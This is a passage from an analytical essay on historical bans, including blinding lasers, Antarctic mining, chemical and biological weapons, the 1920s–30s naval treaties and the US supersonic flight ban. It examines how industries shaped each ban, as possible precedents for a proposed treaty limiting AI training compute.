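Armies relied on laser rangefinders, which measure distance by timing a reflected pulse, and target designators, which mark the spot that a guided bomb should hit. Of the 13 countries that spoke about lasers at a preparatory meeting in August 1994, 12 favoured a ban, but many of them wanted wording that protected these devices. Britain warned that an early draft would force it to restrict normal use of its lasers and accept less accurate weapons. There was a real risk of accidents. Human Rights Watch describes a German teenager who was watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away when a red flash from it damaged the sight in both his eyes.

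A limit on power would not have separated the weapons from the tools very well. A rangefinder that emits 10 millijoules in 14 nanoseconds has a peak power of about 0.7 megawatts, and designators can exceed this. Norinco advertised 15 megawatts for the ZM-87. A limit between these figures might have covered the ZM-87, but a much weaker beam can blind someone looking through magnifying optics.

The drafters therefore defined the weapon by its purpose, but they still had to settle what "specifically designed" meant. France took it to mean "exclusively", Britain preferred "primarily", and the American delegation said it covered any weapon with blinding as one of its functions. At the Red Cross's urging, the negotiators wrote the American reading into the text. They also made governments responsible for avoiding accidental blinding through training and other precautions, so that a soldier who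 blinded somebody with a rangefinder would not face a war crimes charge.

The protocol deals only with weapons, so it did not cover civilian lasers. Many laser companies reported their best-ever results for 1995, according to Laser Focus World's *Doors open on opportunities* (1996). The ban did not cause those results, but it posed no threat to the companies.

When a ban defines a weapon by its purpose, a maker can get around it by changing the stated purpose. As the protocol entered into force in July 1998, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but appeared to be adapting others as dazzlers, which are supposed to blind only for a moment. Doswald-Beck had already pointed out that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.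 The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that Norinco built 22 ZM-87s, several of which it apparently sold abroad, and that Chinese firms have since shown rifle-sized dazzlers at police equipment fairs. The ban left arms makers a legal market for dazzlers, which American and British troops used at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### A precedent for the superintelligence treaty?

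Scher and colleagues quote Article 1 of the protocol as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. They concede that it does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, but it also leaves deliberate development legal. The technology was also more than a prospect, since it already had a sales leaflet.

Elsewhere in the draft, they claim only that precedents show governments can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work. The laser protocol does support this weaker claim, since it shows that states will sometimes renounce a weapon early when they give up little by doing so and none of them has to admit inspectors.

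But the parts of the draft treaty that would burden an industry have no counterpart in the protocol. The laser negotiators based their ban on a device's purpose. Scher and colleagues would presume that anyone who trains a model above their compute limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated aim. An equivalent rule for lasers would have capped the power of every laser sold and sent inspectors into the factories, and a $3 billion industry would have had good reason to fight it. The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent for this stricter kind of rule.

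### Antarctic mining, the case with no miners

The ban on mining in Antarctica fits the critics' premise almost perfectly. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and sets territorial claims aside, does not mention minerals. Interest in them grew in 1973, when the research ship *Glomar Challenger* found traces of hydrocarbon gas under the Ross Sea and the Arab oil embargo drove up oil prices. A few companies asked governments about exploration. An internal US Geological Survey estimate, based on very little data, put the oil under the continental shelf at tens of billions of barrels. In 1977 the treaty's members agreed to hold off on mineral exploration and mining while they worked out rules.

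Negotiators finished the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington in June 1988. It would have permitted mining in stages. A company with a sponsoring state could prospect after giving notice. Before it could explore, a commission of member states had to open the area by consensus, so any single member could keep the area closed. A smaller regulatory committee then had to issue a permit. Extraction needed further approval. Operators would have been liable for damage even if they were not at fault.

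The Antarctic mining convention never took effect. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground and leaked fuel near an American research station, and two months later the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Environmental groups and the French oceanographer Jacques Cousteau campaigned for a complete ban. In May, Australia announced that it would not sign, and France soon took the same side. Both countries claim territory in Antarctica, and the convention could not enter into force without the claimants, so their refusal blocked it. Australia's motives seem to have been partly economic. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, saw little benefit in helping to open a rival source of minerals when Australia had large mines of its own. If a mining industry influenced the outcome at all, it probably helped the ban.

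The Madrid Protocol followed in October 1991. Its Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The United States held out for several weeks in mid-1991 because it wanted a way to reopen the question. It secured a provision that lets any of the treaty's voting members call a review conference from 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect. Contrary to a common belief, the ban continues after that date, and members could lift it only if a binding system for regulating mining was in place. A state could withdraw if a change it had proposed was adopted but had not taken effect after three years.

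The Antarctic mining ban cost companies only the option to mine later, and nobody had paid much for that option. Ice covers nearly all of the rock, icebergs drift through the likely drilling areas, and the oil price had collapsed in 1986. No company had found a deposit worth extracting, let alone hired miners or signed up customers. Developers of advanced AI also hold an option on future profits, but they have spent heavily on it. The Antarctic case is therefore good evidence that governments can ban an industry that does not yet exist, but almost no evidence about what happens when investors want their money back.

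### Chemical weapons, and the industry that stayed open

Chemical weapons are a much harder problem because their ingredients have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it was also the first gas an army used on a large scale to kill, in 1915. Phosgene killed more soldiers than chlorine did in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, defines what it bans by purpose, as the laser protocol does. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A tonne of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon if packed into bombs. Unlike the laser protocol, the convention also bans development, production and stockpiling, and it has inspectors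 to check compliance.

Inspectors cannot watch every chemical plant, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely they are used in lawful industry. A plant must declare its activities above a set annual quantity of a listed chemical, and may receive routine inspections above a higher one.

| Category | Examples | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
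|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams, for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration figure |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
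| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and dyes, but it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. A factory that uses 800 kilograms a year does not have to declare anything. At five tonnes, it must report what it uses and why. At 20 tonnes, it can expect inspectors, who normally give 48 hours' notice, stay for up to four days and come no more than twice a year. They check that the quantities add up and that the plant is not making anything from Schedule 1.

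Governments can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because the threat of one deters violations or because governments consider a request too hostile. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on this procedure.

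American chemical companies helped to design these rules. Their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators for more than a decade, and companies opened working plants for trial inspections. They could help readily because they had no nerve gas business to protect. The superpowers' arsenals came from government plants, and by the 1980s American companies did not want to contribute to them. In 1990, when the US Army needed thionyl chloride for new nerve gas shells, two of the companies that made it refused to sell it.

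The industry also had things to gain. The 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, had badly damaged its reputation, as had the news that Western firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme. Inspections were likely anyway, and companies that took part in the talks could press for advance notice and protection for trade secrets, both of which are in the convention.

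Once the treaty existed, trade gave companies another reason to support it. Members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect. If the United States had stayed out, its exporters could no longer have sold these chemicals to member countries, and the association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. The association lobbied hard for ratification, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. As Olson's theory predicts, companies with a concentrated interest paid for a campaign, but in this case they campaigned for the ban.

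The chemical weapons ban is the best evidence in the arms control record that governments can police a forbidden product inside a profitable industry. Its success depended on the industry not wanting to make the weapons. It also depended on the quantities involved, because an army needs tonnes of nerve gas to fight with, so exempting a few grams in a laboratory creates little risk.

### Why the same method failed for biological weapons

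A limit in kilograms on the bacteria a laboratory keeps in its freezer would mean very little, because bacteria multiply so quickly. With all the food and space it needs, a single bacterium that divides every half hour would double 48 times in a day, producing about 280 trillion cells. At roughly a trillionth of a gram each, they would weigh about 280 grams. The fermenters that grow bacteria for a weapon are also much like those that grow them for a vaccine.

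The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva tried to add a verification protocol requiring governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits, and allow investigations of alleged violations.

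The American drug industry, chiefly through its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits, though it would accept investigations based on serious evidence. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the exact conditions in which it grows, and a visitor could carry off the strain on a swab. The companies also feared that a mistaken suspicion would become public and ruin a product's reputation. Chemical companies had worried about secrets too, but inspectors at chemical plants could often settle the main question by checking quantities and testing for a short list of substances. A biological inspector would need to understand what a plant was doing and why.

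On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the convention's review conference broke up without agreement.

The histories attribute the protocol's failure to more than the drug companies. Jez Littlewood's *The Biological Weapons Convention: A Failed Revolution* (2005) spreads the responsibility across several governments and the negotiating process. Kenneth Ward, an American arms control official, blamed the negotiators' original instructions in *The BWC Protocol: Mandate for Failure* (2004). Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment, but Western states refused. Russia wanted lists of agents and quantity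 thresholds, which others thought useless or harmful.

The American government also had secrets to protect. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a germ bomb, as part of what officials called defensive research. European drug companies had much the same trade secrets as American ones, but their governments were prepared to accept the draft. If the industry's objections alone had decided the matter, Britain and Germany would probably have refused too.

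The companies probably mattered more before 2001 than at the end. Their resistance to routine visits made American negotiators cautious for years and helped weaken the text, until critics could plausibly say it would catch nobody. The companies opposed inspection, but no drug company campaigned for the right to make biological weapons, and the 1972 ban stayed in force.

### How much of the premise survives

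Of these four cases, only Antarctic mining had no industry. Blinding lasers had the beginnings of one, with a few arms contractors that had built prototypes, a Chinese product on sale and customers who were not very keen. Governments ran the forbidden chemical and biological weapons programmes, while a large and profitable civilian industry worked with the same materials and much of the same equipment.

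The premise that the cited bans fell on technologies with no commercial base is therefore nearly true of the banned products but false of the technologies behind them. No company in any of the four cases had to give up a major source of income. But chemical and drug manufacturers had a great deal at stake in how governments checked compliance, and they took opposite positions because the chemical makers got an inspection system they could accept, while the drug makers were offered one they thought would reveal their secrets.

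## Battleship limits between rival powers, 1922 to 1936

The yards that built battleships in 1921 had far more to lose than the chemical and laser firms. Those in the United States, Britain and Japan held orders for more than 20 battleships and battlecruisers. No government thought of its navy's suppliers as an ordinary industry. On 6 February 1922 the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy, and nearly all of that work stopped.

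The treaty let navies keep battleships, but it capped the power of each ship and the total tonnage of each navy, and it imposed a ten-year moratorium on new construction.

### What the treaty limited

Under the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a calibre above 16 inches. This was well below what the yards were already building. The two battleships under construction in the Brooklyn Navy Yard would have displaced 43,200 tons each, according to Stobo (2004), in *A Worker's History of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, 1925-1945*. Each country also had a ceiling on its total tonnage:

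| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start a new capital ship until November 1931, and after that a navy could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old. The treaty also closed some ways around the cap. Yards in the five countries could not build ships above the treaty's size limit for foreign customers, and governments could not sell or give their warships to other navies. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old battleship, but it usually could not fit bigger guns.

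The treaty limited tonnage as a proxy for power, much as proposed AI limits use compute. It counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with her crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Each government calculated this figure for its own ships and reported it to the others, and nobody had a right to inspect the ships.

The hardest bargaining was over ships that were unfinished or newly completed. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference in November 1921 with a list of ships for each navy to scrap. It included Japan's new *Mutsu*, which the Japanese insisted on keeping. That gave them two battleships designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The Americans then insisted on finishing two modern ships of their own, and Britain concluded that it had to build two to preserve the ratio, as a minister told Parliament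 (Hansard, 1922). Sparing the *Mutsu* therefore led to the completion of four other ships, although the Americans gave up two older battleships in exchange and the British gave up four.

### What the yards lost

Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships, 15 of them still under construction (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*). The final treaty let the United States finish two of the 15 and turn two more into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The other 11 were a total loss. The navy sank one of them, the *Washington*, as a target in 1924, three years after its launch.

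Britain scrapped 20 capital ships and abandoned four new battlecruisers. The navy minister told Parliament that the four would have cost about £30 million and that the government had saved all but £2 million of that (Hansard, 1926). He estimated that keeping each one in service would have cost another £500,000 a year.

Hughes's list for Japan had 25 ships, some of which existed only as plans. Work on the battleships *Tosa* and *Kaga* stopped the day before the treaty was signed. According to Osprey Publishing, the army took the *Tosa*'s guns for coastal defence and the navy sank its hull after gunnery trials. The *Kaga* became an aircraft carrier because an earthquake had wrecked the ship Japan had meant to convert.

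The treaty's effect on jobs is harder to separate from the effect of the war's end. The Brooklyn yard had 16,704 workers in December 1918 and 3,641 in August 1922, fewer than in 1915. But American navy yards had moved to a shorter working week in July 1921, four months before the conference opened, so the treaty deepened a slump that had already begun. After four years of repair work and some lobbying by its workers, Brooklyn got a cruiser to build in 1926. Hall thinks private American builders suffered less than British ones. Many had been merchant shipbuilders or general engineering firms before the war and were glad to give up naval work.

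When the British Admiralty suspended work on the four battlecruisers in November 1921, Beardmore's steelworks in Glasgow closed, immediately affecting 3,000 workers. A month later, an MP asked the Admiralty to spend the money in some other way that would relieve unemployment in the shipbuilding districts (Hansard, 1921). Some firms turned to building merchant ships, and others closed.

Japanese yards had other work to turn to. Mitsubishi's Nagasaki yard had been building the battleship *Tosa*, and Kawasaki's Kobe yard the *Kaga*. Both yards went on to build large cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number.

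### Why the governments agreed

Only governments bought battleships. A shipbuilder that lost an order had no private customers to turn to, and the five largest buyers could close most of the market by agreeing not to order. Those governments also kept the money they saved. The firms therefore faced a handful of treasuries with large savings at stake, rather than the scattered public described in Olson's theory.

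Britain was short of money and owed large war debts, mostly to the United States. In 1919 a Cabinet committee proposed a naval budget of £60 million, down from £334 million in 1918-19. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, nevertheless wanted eight new capital ships that would cost £84 million, as much as the whole navy received in 1920-21. Hall argues that if Britain had refused parity with the United States, its fleet would have become much smaller than the American fleet, because Britain could not match American industry.

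The United States could afford a naval race, as Fanning (1994) notes in *Peace and Disarmament*, but Congress did not want to pay for one. Senator William Borah demanded talks with Britain and Japan on halving naval construction for five years, and his campaign became so popular that President Harding called a conference partly to regain control of his party. American naval advisers wanted to build up to 820,000 tons of capital ships before accepting a limit, but Harding and Hughes overruled them. The unfinished hulls may have been more useful to Hughes in the negotiations than at sea, since he could give them up in exchange for cuts to foreign fleets before Congress refused to finish them.

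The navy took the largest share of Japan's national budget. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or strengthen old ones across much of the western Pacific. This made Japan very hard to attack in its own waters, a protection that more ships could not easily have provided.

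### How the race moved to cruisers

Beatty accepted the ratio for battleships but refused to extend it to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. He argued that Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade and colonies, however many its rivals had. The treaty therefore limited the size of these ships but not their number. A warship other than a capital ship or carrier could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. Hardly any cruisers afloat came close to these limits, which let Britain keep even its largest recent ones, with their 7.5-inch guns and displacement of just under 10,000 tons.

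The treaty's upper limit for cruisers, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, soon became the normal size. A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns risked meeting a larger one, so all five navies built up to the limit. Hall calls these ships "Washington" cruisers because their designers were trying to make the most powerful ship that would escape the rules for capital ships. They were not especially good weapons, because they suited gunnery duels and there were few of those in the Second World War.

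Navies also shifted effort into aircraft carriers. The treaty limited their total tonnage, but carriers were almost the only warships above 10,000 tons that naval architects could still design from scratch. Carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the total, and Japan began one, the *Ryūjō*, in 1929. The next treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed this loophole and restricted the guns on these small carriers.

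Some governments exceeded the limits. Japan declared its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes of cruiser at 10,000 tons, but Hall writes that they reportedly displaced some 3,000 tons more. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff worked out that she was well over the limit. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced about 36,000 tons, 3,000 above the maximum for a converted carrier. The US Navy relied on the clause about adding protection to old ships, a generous reading because these two were not yet finished.

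Outsiders could count a cruiser's guns and estimate its length, so nobody could hide a fleet of cruisers. Weight was much harder to check. The treaty's measurements were good enough to detect an illegal battleship but not a cruiser that was 10% or even 30% too heavy.

### A lobbyist at Geneva

In the summer of 1927, President Coolidge brought the three largest navies together in Geneva to limit cruisers. Britain said it needed about 70, many of them small ships for guarding trade routes. The Americans had fewer overseas bases and wanted larger ships with 8-inch guns. Neither side gave way, and the conference failed.

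American shipbuilders stood to gain if the 1927 Geneva naval conference failed. That spring, three of them hired William Shearer, a publicist for a bigger navy, to attend it for $25,000. The three were Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News Shipbuilding and American Brown Boveri, which owned a yard in New Jersey. In a letter that appears with Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), Bethlehem's president later insisted that the company had wanted only an observer.

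Shearer got hold of a press ticket and distributed violent attacks on British policy and good faith, according to William Bridgeman, the former navy minister who had led the British delegation (*Against Britain*, Auckland Star, 1929). Back in Washington, he gave congressmen pamphlets and statistics supporting a bill for 15 new cruisers, as Time's *Army & Navy* reported.

The public learned of the arrangement in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay and boasted of his efforts to "break up" the conference, according to Time's *National Affairs*. President Herbert Hoover, who was preparing new talks with Britain, publicly demanded an explanation from the companies on 6 September, and the Senate ordered an investigation.

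A shipbuilding executive told the senators that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to the newspaper report *Big Navies*. He added that American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 to get Congress to pass the 1928 merchant marine act, which subsidised civilian shipping. That was about three times what the companies had paid Shearer, who was supposed to protect warship building. Bethlehem's chairman, Charles Schwab, called the hiring "most unwise", according to *Big Navy Propaganda*, and said he had not known of it until months later.

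Shearer probably did not change the result at Geneva. He made his boasts in a lawsuit over payment for his work, which gave him reason to exaggerate. Under questioning, he did not claim to have broken up the conference, and he said no American delegate had wanted it to fail, according to *Naval Propagandist*. The journalist Drew Pearson, who had been in Geneva, testified that Shearer was a real influence against goodwill between the two countries and that he had often seen him with the naval experts (Poverty Bay Herald, *U.S. Naval Scandal*, 1929). This is good evidence that Shearer had access and caused irritation. But the two governments had incompatible cruiser policies, and Stobo blames the failure on poor preparation.

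Hiring him still made sense for the companies. A single cruiser contract was worth millions of dollars, so spending $25,000 was reasonable even if he was unlikely to succeed. It turned out badly because the exposure gave Hoover someone to blame publicly just as he was trying to revive the talks.

### London in 1930 and Japan's withdrawal

Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, settled much of their disagreement before the next conference met in London in January 1930. Hoover also suspended preparations for three cruisers as a sign of good faith. The resulting treaty extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and required the United States to scrap three more battleships, Britain five and Japan one. It also put ceilings on all three navies' smaller classes of ship for the first time.

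| Country | Cruisers with 8-inch guns (tons) | Cruisers with 6-inch guns (tons) | Destroyers (tons) | Submarines (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 | 150,000 | 52,700 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 | 150,000 | 52,700 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 | 105,500 | 52,700 |

The figures, which Stobo takes from the US Navy's annual report, show that the Americans got more of the large cruisers they wanted and the British got more of the small ones. This solved the problem that the negotiators had failed to solve in Geneva. Japan's total for the four classes was about 70% of the American total.

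France and Italy stayed outside these limits, so Britain wanted an "escalator clause", which let a member exceed its quota if construction by an outsider threatened it. Competition also moved again, this time to 6-inch cruisers. Japan's *Mogami* class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns on an official 8,500 tons, and the Americans and British responded with large 6-inch cruisers of their own. After the treaties expired, the Japanese navy replaced the *Mogami* class's 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch guns.

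In Japan, the London treaty set off a constitutional crisis. Many naval officers had resented the lower ratio since 1922, and nationalists treated the new agreement as another humiliation. The government had to promise the navy more money to get it to accept the treaty. Hall believes the treaties discredited the liberal politicians who signed them and helped the militarists take over, although he also gives weight to the economic depression.

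Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's rules, one member's notice ended it for all members, in this case on 31 December 1936. The Japanese navy had planned for this. Hall notes that many ships in its 1931 and 1934 programmes were due for completion in 1937, and its designers had started work on the *Yamato* class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty in London in March 1936, but it did not limit the size of their fleets. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan refused to accept the lower limit, and Japan refused.

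### Did the limits restrain the race or redirect it?

Hall concludes that the treaty system failed to halt naval rivalry because it left out too many countries and too many kinds of ship. However, he considers the original Washington treaty a genuine act of disarmament. He also credits the treaties with slowing technical change, since a battleship or cruiser launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier.

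Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) argues that the naval treaties restrained the democracies far more than they restrained Japan. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) defends the Washington agreements because they addressed political disputes in the Pacific as well as ships, but is more critical of the narrower deals that followed.

The tonnage figures suggest that only part of the effort moved from battleships to other warships. The United States abandoned six battleships of 43,200 tons each, or 259,200 tons. From 1920 to 1932 it built only 197,670 tons of warships of every kind, by Stobo's count, which evidently leaves out ships begun earlier. American naval building therefore shrank a great deal. Britain built 472,318 tons in the same years and Japan 410,467, so the case that they redirected their effort is much stronger. It is strongest for Japan, which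 started with a smaller economy than Britain's.

The treaty was not responsible for all of the American restraint. The United States let its fleet fall below the permitted level to save money, while Japan built up to its limit, as Nofi notes in *Book Review*, a review of John Jordan's *Warships After Washington*. The treaty may also have saved Britain less than it appears. According to a history on the website Navy General Board, the Cabinet never seriously intended to pay for the four battlecruisers it cancelled. If so, Britain traded away ships it would not have built. The American hulls are better evidence of the treaty's effect because they were already under construction, although Congress might have cut funding for some of them anyway.

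Beatty had objected to the ten-year holiday partly because idle yards and armour works would be expensive to maintain, and the armour works did prove expensive. Cruisers need far less heavy armour than battleships, and by 1926 one of Britain's five armour plants could have supplied every cruiser planned until 1931, according to Hansard (1926). The Admiralty kept all five going by giving each a share of the orders at higher prices, according to Hansard (1926) from the following week. When critics complained about the expense, the navy minister replied in Hansard (1927) that the country was lucky to retain plant of such national importance.

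These small orders did not preserve enough capacity. Firms merged or closed during the lean years. Hall describes the Vickers-Armstrong combine as the remaining monopoly supplier, which worked closely with the Admiralty to keep a skilled workforce together. When Britain began building battleships and armoured carriers again in the late 1930s, it had to order thousands of tons of armour from Czechoslovakia. The treaty partly caused this shortage, as did years of low naval budgets and the collapse of merchant shipbuilding in the depression. The United States had a smaller specialist industry to lose, and it began rearming in 1933, two years before Britain.

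## The ban on supersonic flight over land

In March 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft by regulation from flying over the country faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special permission. Slower flight stayed legal, and American airlines grew from about 200 million passengers a year to more than 900 million. The naval treaties could stop battleship building because the main customers agreed to stop buying, whereas airliners have hundreds of customers and nobody has negotiated a treaty on their speed. The speed limit has outlasted every naval treaty of the 1920s and 1930s, but the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace it.

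### Six months of booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft that flies faster than sound compresses the air ahead of it into shock waves, which trail behind it in a cone. The waves usually merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, before they reach the ground, where people hear a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic. The physicist William Shurcliff estimated in 1970 that people would hear it across a strip 40 to 60 miles wide, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* At a width of 50 miles, a single 2,500-mile flight across the country would expose an area slightly larger than New Mexico.

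Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, and the next year President Kennedy committed the United States to building a bigger and faster one. Nobody knew whether people would put up with the sonic booms, so the FAA tested them on Oklahoma City. For six months from February 1964, it subjected the city to eight booms a day, starting at seven each morning. It received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for cracked walls, broken windows and other damage. The city council asked for the flights to stop.

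The FAA still presented the test as a success, because nearly three-quarters of residents told University of Chicago researchers that they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely. But that share had fallen from 91% to 73%, while the share who were more than a little annoyed had risen from 37% to 56%. Almost four in ten believed the booms had damaged their homes. The city was also favourable to aviation, with an air force base and a large FAA centre. If a national network of supersonic routes had passed over 100 million people, and 27% of them had found the booms intolerable, 27 million people would have had reason to complain.

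### Boeing's airliner and the timing of the ban

Boeing won the contract for the American aircraft in 1966. Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967, and by June it had about 230 members in 18 states. Under Olson's theory, such a group would have little chance against Boeing. But the league gained allies, including environmental groups, economists who doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself, and atmospheric scientists who feared for the ozone layer. The handling of damage claims in Oklahoma City had also turned Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma against the project, which he might have been expected to defend.

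The opponents' greatest advantage was that the project depended on public money. They only had to persuade Congress to stop funding it, not to ban it, and Congress ended the funding in 1971.

The cancellation of Boeing's project probably made the ban easier to adopt, but it was not the original reason for it. The FAA first proposed the ban in April 1970, when Boeing was still working on the aircraft. The proposal may even have been meant to help Boeing, since it addressed the main complaint, sonic booms over land, and left the ocean routes open. By the time the FAA issued the final rule, two years after the cancellation, no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner in development. The airliners the rule would restrict were Concorde and its Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144.

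If Boeing's supersonic airliner had entered service, the company might have obtained exemptions like those the FAA later gave Concorde. In 1978 the FAA set takeoff and landing noise limits for supersonic airliners but exempted any Concorde that had flown before 1980. It also did not hold that generation of Concordes to the stricter standard for new subsonic jets, because it judged compliance neither economically reasonable nor technologically practicable.

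### Did the law keep supersonic travel small?

Concorde began carrying paying passengers in January 1976. It flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. The American ban kept it mostly to ocean routes. When Braniff ran Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, its pilots had to stay below Mach 1, so passengers sat in a cramped cabin without the benefit of supersonic speed. The manufacturers built only 20 Concordes, and 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned.

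There is good evidence that Concorde would have struggled even without the ban. It carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, two months before the ban became final, though they had known of the proposal for almost three years. The Soviet Union let the Tu-144 fly supersonic over its own territory, but Aeroflot withdrew it from passenger service after 55 flights. The Tu-144 was also unreliable, so its failure is not conclusive. Concorde retired in 2003 because of high costs and a fall in passenger numbers after a fatal crash in 2000, according to Fox Business' *Faster-than-sound passenger flights could soon return to US skies* (2026). Supersonic flight over the ocean remained legal, but no company built a successor for those routes.

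The law and the economics are hard to separate completely, because a ban on the best routes raises the cost of each aircraft. If an airliner costs $10 billion to develop and the maker sells 400, each sale has to recover $25 million. If the maker can sell only 100, for use over oceans, each has to recover $100 million. But a lower development cost per aircraft would not have reduced Concorde's fuel consumption, and economics was probably the bigger obstacle for aircraft of that generation. The ban may have done more to discourage companies from designing quieter aircraft later.

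### Why the FAA limited speed instead of noise

The FAA explained in 1973 that it wanted to protect people from sonic booms, not to limit speed for its own sake. But researchers could not tell it what level of boom was acceptable, and the technology of the time could not reliably monitor or control booms in flight. Speed was much easier to regulate, because a pilot can read it from an instrument and an aircraft flying below Mach 1 makes no boom.

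Speed was therefore a proxy for the harm, as training compute and perplexity are proxies for dangerous capability in AI. A limit on a proxy can permit something harmful or forbid something harmless.

Concordes approaching from the Atlantic obeyed the 1973 rule by slowing down before they reached the United States, but some of their booms still carried to the coast. In 1978 the FAA added a clause that limits the harm itself. Aircraft flying to or from American airports must not let a sonic boom reach American soil, wherever they are when they fly supersonic. The clause was practical because crews could follow flight limits worked out in advance and had room over the ocean to stay far enough from the coast.

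The rule forbids harmless flights slightly above Mach 1 at high altitude. Sound travels faster in warm air, in proportion to the square root of the absolute temperature. Air is typically at 217 kelvin at cruising altitude and 288 kelvin at the ground, so sound travels about 1.15 times as fast near the ground (√(288/217)). As a shock wave descends into warmer air, it bends away from the ground. If the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound near the ground, the wave turns back up before it arrives. In still air, an aircraft can therefore fly at up to about Mach 1.15 without an audible boom, although wind and weather change the figure. Engineers call this technique Mach cutoff. Only a faint rumble reaches the ground, which NASA, the US space agency, compared to background street noise.

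The FAA foresaw in 1973 that such flights might become possible, and it offered special authorisations partly so that companies could demonstrate them. It had issued only four by mid-2026, the first in 2003. An application costs a company about $111,000, which is little compared with the cost of designing an aircraft. The main drawback was that the authorisation covered only research and testing, usually in an isolated area, so a company could prove that its aircraft was quiet and still be unable to sell tickets for supersonic flights over land.

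Regulators wanted evidence about quiet supersonic aircraft before they relaxed the ban, but companies had little reason to build one while the ban stood. In 1990 the FAA proposed takeoff and landing limits for future supersonic aircraft, but withdrew them four years later for lack of research. NASA did much of the work on quieter designs because it did not need customers.

### What changed when Boom had something to sell

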